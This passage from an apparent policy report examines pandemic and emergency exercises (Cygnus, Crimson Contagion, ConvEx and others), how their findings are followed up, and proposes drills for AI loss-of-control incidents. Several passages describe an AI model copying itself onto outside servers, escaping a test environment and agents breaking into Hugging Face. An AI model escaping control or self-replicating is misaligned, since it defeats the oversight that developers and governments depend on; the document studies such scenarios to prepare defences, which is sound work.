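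The attention also brought money for more general work. In 2002 the CDC offered $918 million to 62 state, territorial and local health agencies. Jonathan Tucker, a biological weapons expert, argued in the wire story that systems built against bioterrorism would also protect people from natural outbreaks such as West Nile virus. He was right in principle, but funding fell in each of the next two years, and the budget proposed for 2005 was $829 million, about 10 per cent below 2002. The decline was modest, and the grants did far more for other diseases than the vaccination programme did.

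O'Toole and her colleagues set out to shock influential people in Washington with Dark Winter, and they did. She later said that the exercise had "succeeded magnificently". Officials who took part had at least once faced problems with hospitals, public communication and federal authority, all of which would matter in the next pandemic. But the people the exercise persuaded rarely learned which results came from evidence and which from the designers' assumptions.

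An exercise about a single AI system that copies itself onto outside servers could shape policy in the same way. The control team would have to choose how fast the system copies itself, and that choice would matter even more than Dark Winter's assumption of ten infections per case. If the copies double every six hours, one becomes about 65,000 in four days, but if they double once a day, it becomes 16. Ministers who saw only the first figure might spend most of the budget on emergency shutdown switches for data centres, which would do little about a system that caused harm slowly from inside a company's own network. The briefing should show both figures, with the evidence for each. Before buying anything because of the exercise, officials should check whether the purchase would also help in several very different AI emergencies, which is the idea behind capabilities-based planning.

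## What happens to findings after the exercise

Dark Winter's best-known finding was the shortage of smallpox vaccine, and within months a manufacturer, a contract and a budget were in place to address it. Few findings get this far. Someone has to write the problem down, an official has to take responsibility for it, a budget holder has to provide money and staff, and a later exercise has to check that the fix works. A finding can be lost at any of these steps.

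Suppose four findings in five survive each step. Then 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) survive all four, so an exercise with 22 findings would lead to about nine working fixes. Four in five is a respectable rate, and the NSA did no better when it had just to hand over its findings from Eligible Receiver. Perfect reports alone would raise the overall share only to 51 per cent. To fix four findings in five overall, an agency would need a success rate of about 95 per cent at every step. In practice the steps are not independent, because a minister who cares about a problem will push it through all four. Findings with a powerful backer are therefore more likely to be fixed than this calculation suggests, and the rest are less likely.

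The next table follows four exercises through the steps.

| Step | Alice, February 2016 | Cygnus, October 2016 | Crimson Contagion, August 2019 | Korean laboratory exercise, December 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded | 12 actions | 22 lessons | Final report dated January 2020 | Need for a test that detects any coronavirus |
| Given an owner | No | A new board | Usually an agency, with no deadline | The task force that held the exercise |
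| Funded | Quarantine study put on hold | Too few staff | Mostly after the pandemic began | Done in the agency's own laboratory |
| Tested again | By COVID-19 | By COVID-19 | By COVID-19 | On a patient, three weeks later |

### Cygnus: eight lessons out of 22

Public Health England recorded the lessons of Cygnus clearly enough. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), a sub-committee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, four months after the exercise. Theresa May, the prime minister, called pandemic flu the greatest risk the country faced, but nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus, that British plans could not cope with a severe pandemic.

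The ministers agreed that officials would plan for pandemics with different characteristics, look at more radical ways of controlling transmission, and consider whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home. The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board under the Cabinet Office and the health department to take the work forward. The board's work plan, written two months after the meeting, left out all three ideas, though they were closer to what Britain would need in March 2020 than most of what the plan contained.

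The plan covered hospital capacity, adult social care, the handling of deaths, staff absence, a draft emergency law and public messages, with a deadline of early 2018. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, the head of the government's civil emergencies staff, warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. The following April, ministers put the deadline back by a year. The ministers' sub-committee did not meet after February 2017, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. The board met on 23 January 2020, the day China locked down Wuhan.

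The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation*, a progress table dated 26 June 2020, shows that officials had finished work on eight of the 22 lessons. The lessons differed greatly in importance. The board had completed the draft law, which officials drew on when they wrote the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, and some of the work on excess deaths. It had not completed the plans for extra capacity in hospitals and social care, or the revision of the national pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011.

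Social care is the most serious of these failures because it was not a new finding. Wales had held its own part of Cygnus in 2014, and the worst weakness it exposed was uncertainty about whether adult care services could cope. The 2016 exercise exposed the same weakness across the country.

The board may even have done some harm by giving ministers less reason to ask who was responsible for the Cygnus lessons. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found it reassuring to have "a resourced structure to make it happen", but the board stopped meeting four months after he took office. A minister who heard that nobody was responsible for the lessons would probably have asked why.

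Scotland worked from the same 22 recommendations and had eight left to finish when the pandemic arrived, compared with 14 for the UK. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because they were taken on different dates and the Scottish one covers Scottish tasks. The Scottish board also went seven months without a meeting. Wales did worse because its officials seem to have decided to wait for London to update the 2011 strategy, which it never did.

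### Alice's twelve actions

The twelve actions from Alice, the exercise on a MERS outbreak, never reached a board. The health department, which had commissioned the exercise, was responsible for assigning each action to someone but assigned none of them. Sir Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior official, told the Inquiry that staff had partly pursued some of them. The unfinished actions included a briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak and a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation.

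The department started to study quarantine in East Asia, then put the work on hold in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". In September 2016 its board acknowledged that tracking or quarantining thousands of people would cause significant problems. The study was still on hold in 2020, and Wormald accepted that by then nobody had debated quarantine for large numbers of people in a pandemic.

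An official could have written a briefing paper in a few weeks. The department said in a September 2020 review that understanding the Asian response earlier "might have enabled us to start to build testing systems earlier". The "might" is fair, because a paper alone would not have built any laboratories. But it would have cost so little that lack of money cannot explain why nobody wrote it.

The advice on protective equipment had a more mixed history. Participants in Alice had said that hospitals would need trained staff with enough equipment from the first days of an outbreak. Scotland sent observers to Alice, and its own MERS exercise in 2018, Iris, raised the subject again. One of Scotland's unfinished recommendations from Cygnus was to check that masks fitted the staff who would wear them. The UK had a stockpile in 2020. Wormald said that the country never ran out nationally, although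 some places ran short or had to use the wrong equipment, and Hancock described difficulties in getting supplies out of storage quickly. The exercises had apparently not checked how quickly equipment could be delivered to hospitals.

### Crimson Contagion's report

Crimson Contagion ended on 16 August 2019. Its evaluators found that federal leadership was unclear and that states had no standard way to request supplies. States wrote their requests as essays, which left officials unsure what the states wanted. Federal offices often did not acknowledge requests, so states sent them again, and the duplicates slowed everyone down. One office controlled the stockpiled vaccine, another the national stockpile of other medical supplies, and a third everything else, each with its own tracking system. At least one state requested its full allocation of ventilators, thinking the decision was its own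 to make, but HHS refused after making its own assessment of conditions there.

The evaluators finished quickly by government standards. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October. Robert Kadlec, the official in charge of the exercise, signed the covering message to the final version on 9 December, and its title page is dated January 2020. He intended it for federal, state and local agencies, voluntary groups and private companies, but the handling instructions allowed them to share it only with people who needed to know. Recipients also had to lock it away when unattended and could not copy it without the department's approval. The public learned of the draft in March 2020 from a New York Times article, which Pulse Uganda republished as *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. The department released the final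 report that September, in response to a freedom of information request.

The newspaper found that the administration had done little about many of the lessons, as HuffPost reported at the time. This criticism is too harsh for the largest findings, because nobody could have built a domestic mask industry between October and January, when doctors found the first American case. Other findings needed only a decision. For example, the evaluators suggested that the office in charge of the stockpile design a request form or adopt the one FEMA already used, which would have taken days. Much of the wording was also weak. Several recommendations on supplies use the phrase "should consider", and none has a deadline.

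Some of the problems had come up before. The evaluators noted that participants in earlier exercises had also been confused about whether the Stafford Act covered a pandemic. The series existed because the 2009 flu pandemic, Ebola and Zika had shown that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies that FEMA did not lead. The government therefore had ten years to settle who was in charge, though only a few weeks to act on this report.

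### South Korea, December 2019

On 17 December 2019, the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a tabletop exercise in which a family returns from China with pneumonia of unknown cause and infects colleagues and the medical staff who treat them. One of the roughly two dozen specialists involved told Reuters that the exercise led directly to tools the country used against COVID-19 less than a month later (The Japan Times, 2020).

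Kim, Kang and colleagues, who are scientists at the agency, explain in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency* that the exercise revealed the need for a test that could detect any human or animal coronavirus, including a previously unknown one. Such a test copies a stretch of genetic code that coronaviruses share, and the laboratory then reads the sequence to identify the virus.

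| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 17 December 2019 | Exercise identifies the need for the test |
| 31 December | Wuhan announces a cluster of unexplained pneumonia |
| 3 January 2020 | Task force decides how it will test suspected patients |
| 7 January | Laboratory uses the new test on the first suspected patient, who is negative |
| 20 January | The test and sequencing confirm the first Korean case, a traveller stopped at Incheon airport |
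| 22–24 January | All 18 regional public laboratories begin using the test |
| 9 March | 118 institutions can run about 20,000 tests a day, with a newer test for this virus alone |

The finding went through all four steps in three weeks, if we count a real patient as the second test. It is harder to establish how much of this the exercise caused. Kim and colleagues, who are assessing their own agency, attribute the decision to prepare the laboratory test both to the exercise and to news reports that a new coronavirus was the suspected cause. Scientists had published methods for such a test as early as 2008, and a competent laboratory would probably have thought of it in early January anyway, so the exercise may have saved only days.

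The work that came before the exercise probably mattered more. After MERS spread through South Korean hospitals in 2015, the agency set up a task force for unknown diseases in 2018. The task force wrote a procedure for identifying the cause of a respiratory outbreak and planned regular exercises to practise it. The players on 17 December were therefore checking a system they had already built, and they found a gap in it.

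Participants at Alice, in London, had asked for almost the same thing, a procedure to test for MERS with a plan to increase capacity. The difference was that the Korean players worked in the laboratory that would do the testing, so they could fix the problem without asking another department for permission or money. A quarantine plan needs lawyers, police, hotels and a minister, and the Korean case doesn't show how to act on a finding like that. It does suggest that organisers should identify the findings players can fix themselves and have those fixed before the report is written.

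The agency has since made follow-up an aim of at least one other exercise. *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement* describes a tabletop for the agency's press office that had three stated goals, one of which was to produce a list of improvements.

### Why the same lessons come back

Between 2003 and 2018 the four nations of the UK held 13 major exercises on epidemics. Testing, contact tracing, isolation, border controls and spare capacity in hospitals and care homes often came up. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves", and gave several reasons why officials did not act.

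Several witnesses blamed competing demands, especially Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which absorbed many of the staff who were supposed to be carrying out the Cygnus lessons. Two former ministers pointed out that Yellowhammer also helped, because the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could later redeploy and learned a lot about supply chains. The Inquiry found that the board would have missed its deadline anyway, which seems right, since Hammond's warning about resources came well before Yellowhammer's busiest period. Such interruptions are normal. One official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities, or more than two a year. An agency cannot count on two quiet years to complete a corrective action, so it should break the work into pieces that staff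 can finish between emergencies.

According to the Inquiry, officials also hid unfinished work behind jargon and euphemism, and responded to problems by creating new processes. The readiness board's plan, for example, was full of reviews, frameworks and strategies, and a reader could not easily tell from it whether a hospital could take one more patient than the year before.

Players in Exercise Cygnus relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of reading the plans. Claas Kirchhelle, a historian who gave the Inquiry expert evidence on public health structures, blamed "selective official memory capture" for the failure to act on known weaknesses. Staff turnover makes this worse, because the people who remember why a lesson mattered leave, and only the list of lessons remains.

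Nuclear exercises have produced repeated findings too. In 1977 Carter's telephone line was crowded, and in 1982 Ivy League's stand-in president was flooded with reports. The problems were not identical, but both suggest that the system could not protect the president's attention. Secrecy makes it hard to know whether anyone tried to fix this in the years between. Eligible Receiver did lead to a reorganisation, but only after a real intrusion.

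Secrecy may itself be a reason findings go unused, although the Inquiry calls it only a possible one. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, did not see the conclusions of Cygnus until 2020, when another body's legal action led to the report's release, and it did not hear of Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the quarantine question would have changed councils' planning. That is a judgment made in hindsight, but councils could hardly have acted on a report they had never seen.

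Stephen Morrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies has a more pessimistic explanation. He told Scientific American that he doubts simulations alone can persuade governments to pay for better public health, and wonders whether governments have to live through an epidemic first. Taiwan after SARS and South Korea after MERS fit this view. So does the United States, where Congress passed a preparedness law in 2006 that Thomas Inglesby, one of Dark Winter's designers, credits to exercises and the fresh memory of the 2001 attacks. If Morrison is right, the best use of an exercise is to prepare a list of costed fixes for when a real event makes money available. Most agencies could do this, though it is less ambitious than preventing the disaster.

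### When a company owns the problem

Findings are hardest to follow up when a government cannot fix the problem itself. Private care home providers never had the chance to learn from Cygnus, so they could not tell officials what they would need before they could accept patients.

The same thing happened with testing. In January 2017 a committee of modellers recognised that limited laboratory capacity could hamper diagnosis in a pandemic. Public Health England said it was unlikely to use private laboratories, but did not rule it out. Hancock, who had his own record to defend, told the Inquiry that the agency had refused to use them when a huge expansion was obviously necessary. The agency's former head replied that mass testing had never been part of its job, so if both are right, no one was responsible for expanding laboratory capacity.

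On 27 January 2020, a week after South Korea's first confirmed case, officials met test manufacturers at Seoul's main railway station and told them that emergency approval was coming, according to a Reuters report carried by China Daily. The government had a legal route for quick approval, and it approved the first kit on 4 February. Its scientists gave private laboratories the test procedure and the chemicals. The companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because they expected to sell the kits.

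During the Crimson Contagion exercise, American officials could not work out whether the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, would allow them to make companies produce medical supplies. HHS recommended clarifying the law. President Trump invoked it in March 2020, during the COVID-19 emergency.

Many of the problems found in an exercise on AI loss of control will be for companies to fix, and few of the fixes will be profitable. Suppose a cloud provider takes five hours to disconnect the machines running a suspect model, when its government contract promises one. The provider's lawyers may try to keep that out of the after-action report for fear of liability. The government could agree beforehand that regulators will not punish a company for what an exercise reveals, provided the company fixes it by an agreed date. Before the players go home,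 a named executive should accept the finding, and a named official should accept the government's share of it, such as drafting the order that the provider's engineers would need to see. Someone must also decide whether to secure the fix through a law, a contract or public money, since customers won't pay for it. Three months later, an official should phone the provider's duty engineer without warning, ask for a test machine to be disconnected, and time the response. The official should repeat the test whenever the provider makes a major change to its systems, because the fix may no longer work.

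## Standing exercise programmes as a model

Follow-up, such as an unannounced call to a duty engineer three months after an exercise, happens only if it is someone's job. Governments create such jobs by setting up a standing exercise programme, which is a permanent, funded schedule of exercises with rules for evaluation and follow-up. Three such programmes have run for about twenty years or longer: the US National Exercise Program, the emergency exercises around American nuclear power plants, and the ConvEx series of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They differ most in what happens to a participant who does badly.

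### The US National Exercise Program

In 1998 a Senate committee complained that few agency heads had ever fully taken part in an exercise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). The government responded with TOPOFF, short for "top officials", a series of four full-scale exercises between 2000 and 2007 that simulated terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Three of them took place before Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, but federal agencies were still largely unprepared for it. In 2006 Congress therefore required FEMA to hold a national exercise at least every two years, and to test state and local governments as well as federal agencies.

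The U.S. Code's *Training and exercises* sets ambitious standards. Exercises must be as realistic as practicable, give participants as little notice as is safe and, where practicable, simulate the incapacity of a state or local government. FEMA must also produce after-action reports promptly. The section includes no penalty for an agency that performs badly.

The programme runs in four-year cycles. The Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials, chooses the priorities. FEMA's *2023–2026 Principals' Exercise Priorities* (2023) lists supply chains and recovery among the priorities for that cycle. Every second year the programme holds a National Level Exercise with thousands of participants. In between, states and cities hold their own exercises, which FEMA helps design and evaluate for free.

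Evaluators follow FEMA's common method, comparing performance with the targets for each task and giving each capability one of four grades, from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". They can therefore grade a city's evacuation and a state's laboratory work on the same scale, although the grade still depends on how hard the scenario was. FEMA trains specialists for this work in its Master Exercise Practitioner Program.

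The programme is weaker at following up on exercises than at running them. The public can't read the reports on the national exercises. In May 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FEMA had no formal way of tracking lessons and corrective actions. The Department of Homeland Security agreed and set up a system to rank the reports and give them deadlines. The Congressional Research Service still lists funding for post-exercise improvements as an option for Congress, which suggests that the programme funds exercises more reliably than the improvements that should follow them.

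National exercises are supposed to alternate between natural disasters and hostile attacks, but the recent record is less balanced.

| Year | Main scenario | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Terrorism and other international threats | Held |
| 2018 | Hurricane on the Atlantic coast | Held |
| 2020 | Cyberattack | FEMA cancelled most of it because of COVID-19 |
| 2022 | Earthquake in the Pacific Northwest | Held |
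| 2024 | Hurricane in Hawaii, with cyberattacks in Guam | Held |
| 2026 | Cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure | Began in April and ends in 2027 |

No exercise built mainly around a hostile attack ran in full between 2016 and 2026. The move to an attack scenario in 2026 is therefore overdue, though it also reflects politics. In 2024 FEMA gave a national exercise its first specific objective on climate change, but it describes the 2026 exercise as supporting the current administration's priorities. In the new scenario, a transnational terrorist organisation is behind the attacks. The players include Colorado, federal agencies and the electricity companies' trade association. They are to practise sharing information, managing resources and informing the public during a cyber emergency, all of which an AI incident would also require.

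### Nuclear power plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and officials argued for days over whether to evacuate people living nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, then made workable emergency plans a condition of operating a reactor. FEMA now evaluates the state and local authorities around each plant in an exercise every two years, while the NRC evaluates the plant itself. Fees from the plants' owners pay for FEMA's part.

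An exercise in the week of 27 April 2026 at the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, followed the usual pattern. FEMA planned to assess how Pennsylvania and Maryland would protect people within ten miles and to send its evaluation to the NRC within 90 days for use in licensing decisions, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania and the State* (2026). FEMA decides whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the authorities can take the right protective measures. According to its *Supporting Statement A* (2025), it makes this decision using its professional judgement, after considering factors that include plans, staff, training and equipment as well as exercises.

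In an exercise at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in October 2012, evaluators found no serious failings but six smaller ones. FEMA (2013) told the NRC that participants had repeated one task successfully straight away, three more on 11 December and the last two on 4 January, all within 73 days of the exercise. After more than three years, British officials had finished acting on eight of the 22 lessons from the Cygnus pandemic exercise.

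The comparison makes the nuclear programme look better than it should, because its findings are often minor. In 2024 an exercise for the Cooper plant in Nebraska led to a Level 1 Finding, the more serious of FEMA's two grades, because a state emergency agency had not calibrated radiation instruments. The agency brought the instruments to FEMA's regional office, staff checked the paperwork, and FEMA (2024) closed the finding without asking for another demonstration. That was sensible for uncalibrated instruments, but a county with too few buses would need money and time, and the same deadline might only encourage officials to describe the problem as solved.

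The programme has force because an uncorrected failure can lead to a shutdown. If the NRC finds that emergency preparedness around a plant is inadequate, the operator has four months to correct the problem. After that, the commission must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take some other action. The company would lose income in a shutdown even if a county or state agency had failed the exercise, so it has a strong reason to help those agencies prepare.

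This also gives a local government power over the company. In the 1980s Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in emergency planning for the new Shoreham plant, and the finished reactor never went into commercial operation. Supporters of the plant objected that the county had a veto nobody had voted to give it. Opponents of the plant said the refusal was honest, because the county didn't believe it could evacuate that part of Long Island.

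### ConvEx

The IAEA, which has no power to withdraw licences, bases its exercises on two treaties that governments adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on providing assistance. IAEA (2025) describes three levels of exercise. ConvEx-1 checks whether each country's contact point answers at any hour, and how quickly. ConvEx-2 rehearses one part of the system, such as requesting assistance or predicting how an accident will develop. ConvEx-3 is a full-scale exercise, held every three to five years.

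The smaller exercises make the programme routine. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) reports that the agency held thirteen ConvEx exercises in the year to June 2025. Hosts included Pakistan, Chile, South Korea, Malawi, the United States and Slovenia. One exercise tested how regulators, plant operators and emergency services in 28 countries would inform the public.

The seventh ConvEx-3, held in June 2025, simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant. It lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries. Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures, and teams from seven countries practised measuring radiation from the ground and the air, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). The scenario also included cyber threats and a simulated social media feed.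 Romania's plant operator and nuclear regulator, which developed the scenario, were also among the organisations facing the hardest decisions in the exercise.

Afterwards the IAEA asked participants for feedback and began compiling a report. Countries can also request a visit from outside reviewers, but nobody can force one on them.

| Programme | Who judges | What happens when a participant performs badly? |
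| --- | --- | --- |
| US National Exercise Program | Evaluators who use FEMA's common method | It receives corrective actions in a report the public can't see |
| US nuclear plant exercises | FEMA for state and local authorities, the NRC for the plant | It usually has to show that it has fixed the problem, and the operator may have to shut the reactor if a serious failing persists |
| ConvEx | The IAEA, largely from participants' own feedback | It receives advice and may ask for expert help |

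ConvEx's mildness encourages governments to take part. Joining a ConvEx-3 is voluntary, and fewer governments would register if the IAEA ranked them publicly. A contact point that nobody answers at three in the morning is also embarrassing enough that most governments will fix the problem without a threat.

The World Health Organization (WHO) joined the 2025 exercise as one of the international bodies that would respond to a nuclear accident (WHO, 2025). That April, it had run its own two-day simulation, Exercise Polaris, in which more than 15 countries practised responding to a fictional virus and tried out a new arrangement for coordinating emergency staff across borders. Polaris involved real foreign governments, whereas a control team played them in most national pandemic exercises. But it can't show whether any one country has enough hospital beds or tests.

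### Exercise Pegasus and the three-year proposal

In its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry proposed a standing programme for Britain too, with the UK government and the devolved governments holding a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. Each exercise would cover a pandemic from the first outbreak through multiple waves over several years, and consider how to help vulnerable people. For every civil emergency exercise, the Inquiry also wanted governments to publish a report within three months and an action plan naming who would do what within six months. Governments could withhold these only for reasons of national security.

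Ministers responded in January 2025 with plans for Exercise Pegasus that autumn, and the Scottish Government promised to take part. Pegasus meets the first deadline in a series of exercises due every three years. The next is due by autumn 2028, and whether it happens on time will be better evidence of a standing programme than the size of Pegasus.

Officials prepared for Pegasus with a tabletop exercise called Solaris. Seventeen local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health bodies, reported problems including inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. The organisers planned to use this feedback when writing the Pegasus scenario. That was an improvement on Cygnus, whose planners reused an old scenario.

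The three days of Pegasus were three weeks apart, which gave the control team time to work out how the players' decisions would have affected the epidemic. Nobody could do this during Cygnus. However, the government had announced that the three days would cover emergence, containment and mitigation, so everyone who read the announcement knew before play began that containment would fail. The planners needed it to fail so that they could rehearse mitigation, but this meant that ministers could not have changed the third day by spending heavily on tracing and quarantine on the second.

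Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the recovery phase would take place in summer 2026, with the full report to follow that winter. Whether the report is late depends on which date counts as the end of the exercise. If it is the last day of live play in October 2025, the Inquiry's three months ran out at the end of January 2026. If it is the end of the recovery phase, a winter report would be much closer to the deadline. Either way, councils and hospitals that took part will have waited more than a year for the full findings, unless officials shared them privately.

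Some early findings from Pegasus went into the new pandemic strategy in 2026, which replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. According to National Health Executive, the government will draft a bill with legal options for different kinds of pathogen, help the UK Health Security Agency build up mass testing and contact tracing, and enlarge stockpiles of laboratory chemicals. The lessons from Cygnus covered neither testing nor tracing, but officials had plenty of other reasons to add them after COVID-19, so we can't attribute much of the change to Pegasus. The UK government describes the document as a strategy for building capabilities by 2030, not an operational plan for responding to a pandemic. The 2028 exercise should test the operational plans.

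### The case for a similar programme for AI

AI planners could copy ConvEx-1 almost immediately. A government agency could phone the emergency contact at each of ten AI developers once a month, at random hours, and record how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to suspend a model. Because the task would stay the same, a fall in the median time from three hours to 40 minutes over a year would be evidence of progress. The calls would cost little and would also catch ordinary failures, such as a contact who has left the company.

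Larger exercises are harder to compare. The Los Alamos game ended differently when new players used an old scenario, so a better result in one year may reflect easier injects or a more decisive minister. A programme could make results easier to compare by keeping part of every exercise fixed. Mengesha and colleagues offer suitable questions for this. They imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom officials should consult, and which legal powers they would need to stop it. Evaluators could put those questions to players every time, whatever the rest of the scenario contained, and compare the answers over the years.

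Their pilot study also gives a reason to test the whole response regularly and not only its most visible part. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated were indispensable, so a gap in any one could defeat the response. The researchers rated each capability themselves, at most twice, and call the numbers illustrative. Still, when a response depends on many capabilities, one overlooked weakness matters a great deal.

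Training evaluators would be the slowest part of setting up a programme. FEMA already has a curriculum and graduates. Healthcare Management's *Largest ever national pandemic response exercise planned* reports that Britain's Resilience Academy was due to train more than 4,000 people a year in emergency roles from April 2025. Few of these people could tell whether an engineer's account of a shutdown was plausible, while an AI engineer who could might not notice that two departments had left the room with different ideas of who was in charge. Pairing the two would be cheaper than training either to do both jobs.

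### The case against

Regular exercises teach people to pass the exercise. The authorities around a nuclear plant know roughly when the next one will come and what kind of accident to expect. Congress told FEMA to give minimal notice for this reason, but it is difficult to surprise thousands of people whose employers must release them for the day. At Susquehanna, participants who got one task wrong repeated it immediately after evaluators found the mistake. This shows that they could follow a correction, but not that they would get the task right in a real emergency two years later.

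Organisations also like to write their own tests. American nuclear plants hold separate security exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. In 2026 NRC staff proposed letting plant owners develop the scenarios, subject to the commission's approval, and cutting annual inspection time from 287 hours to between 149 and 170 (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*). The commission approved an overhaul of these inspections that April (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). The staff argued that the changes would shift attention from testing to correcting weaknesses. They may well do so, but plant owners are unlikely to write scenarios that include attacks they have never considered.

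The temptation to let the company being tested design the exercise would be greater with AI, because the developer knows far more about its system than any inspector does. A workable compromise would let the developer describe its systems and safety limits while an outside red team chose the moves. Developers would object that this exposes trade secrets, so the government would have to hold the red team to the same confidentiality duties as security inspectors.

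The most serious objection is that AI changes faster than the exercise cycle. American officials set their exercise priorities in June 2023, and in April 2026 they began a national exercise about terrorists who attack computer networks. Three months later, about 700 AI agents from a company's own test broke into Hugging Face. A programme that took three years to go from choosing a subject to rehearsing it would have prepared players for the wrong opponent, and developers might have replaced the systems in the scenario before the report appeared.

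Part of this can be fixed by reviewing scenarios whenever events cross signposts that officials agreed on beforehand, instead of waiting for a date, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend. If a developer reported that a model had escaped a test environment, for example, the government might have to hold a tabletop on a similar case within 60 days. Scheduled exercises would then be only the minimum. Officials would still need the discipline to hold the extra exercises when they were busiest, and the record is discouraging. FEMA cancelled most of its 2020 national exercise, and many nuclear plant drills and exercises that year were postponed, cancelled or held virtually, according to FEMA's *2021 Annual Report* (2022).

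The objections apply much more strongly to large exercises than to small ones. A phone call to a duty engineer doesn't go out of date when a new model appears, and nobody can script it if it comes at a random hour. A national exercise every two or three years is still worth holding because it brings people together and raises legal questions, but planners should be able to rewrite its scenario in the last month.

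### Existing duties, and who could run the exercises

The best-known AI rules focus on reporting incidents and do not require companies to rehearse for them. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to explain publicly how they would respond to a critical safety incident, but not to practise doing so. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI concentrates on assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

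Company policies have gone further on paper. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy promised exercises for emergencies such as a security breach involving a model's weights. Both companies have since rewritten these documents. A company can drop such a promise whenever it likes, and outsiders would rarely know whether it had held the drills.

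The US government could hold a national exercise on AI loss of control without any new law. Since 2019 the U.S. Code has required FEMA to base its exercises on "credible and emerging threats", and the Principals Committee could choose this subject at its next review. California could ask FEMA for free help with an exercise on the reports it receives under Senate Bill 53. FEMA has little expertise in AI, so it might divide the work as it does around nuclear plants, evaluating the public authorities itself and leaving the developer to a technical body. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, is the obvious candidate for the technical role, although it has no power over developers comparable to the NRC's power over nuclear plants.

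Britain has a similar starting point in its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment. Mengesha and colleagues note that it covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities and used a red team for the first time. The Cabinet Office could add an AI scenario to the next round and ask the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, to play the developer's engineers.

Neither country can threaten to withdraw a developer's licence, because developers don't need one. The nearest substitute is government contracts for AI and cloud services, which could require suppliers to take part in exercises and pass a second test on anything they fail. That would reach most of the large companies, which want government business, but a developer with no public contracts could ignore it.

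No treaty comparable to the two nuclear conventions covers AI accidents, so an international series on the scale of ConvEx-3 is probably years away. Governments could begin with the first level before anyone drafts a treaty. They would need a list of contact points and someone to ring them at night.

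## How to judge whether an exercise was prescient

A standing programme holds many exercises, and sooner or later one of them will resemble a real crisis. Journalists will then call it prescient, as they did with Event 201 and the SIGMA games on Vietnam. Before accepting that, an evaluator has to allow for two effects of hindsight. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it seemed beforehand, which distorts how people judge a single exercise. Hindsight selection is remembering the exercises that resemble what happened and forgetting the rest, which would mislead people even if they judged every exercise they remembered perfectly.

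### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened. The sentence named a different outcome for each group, so it was false for three of them.

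Students who read only the passage gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. The first group gave a Gurkha victory 21.3 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran the test six times, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than those who had read only the passage, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

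Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The Gurkha passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who knew of no outcome rated this fact's relevance 4.28 on a seven-point scale, and those who had read that the British won rated it 5.78. People who read an after-action report after a disaster probably do something similar. After a disaster in care homes, a sentence about them looks like the report's main message, even if it was one of dozens of findings.

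Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helps. Fischhoff asked 80 more students to read an outcome but answer as they would have without knowing it, and their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students guessed the answers of students who did not know the outcome, and overestimated by 8.7 points. In a related study, people estimated the chances of events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. These results are a good reason to distrust an official who recalls, years later, that a game showed him what was coming.

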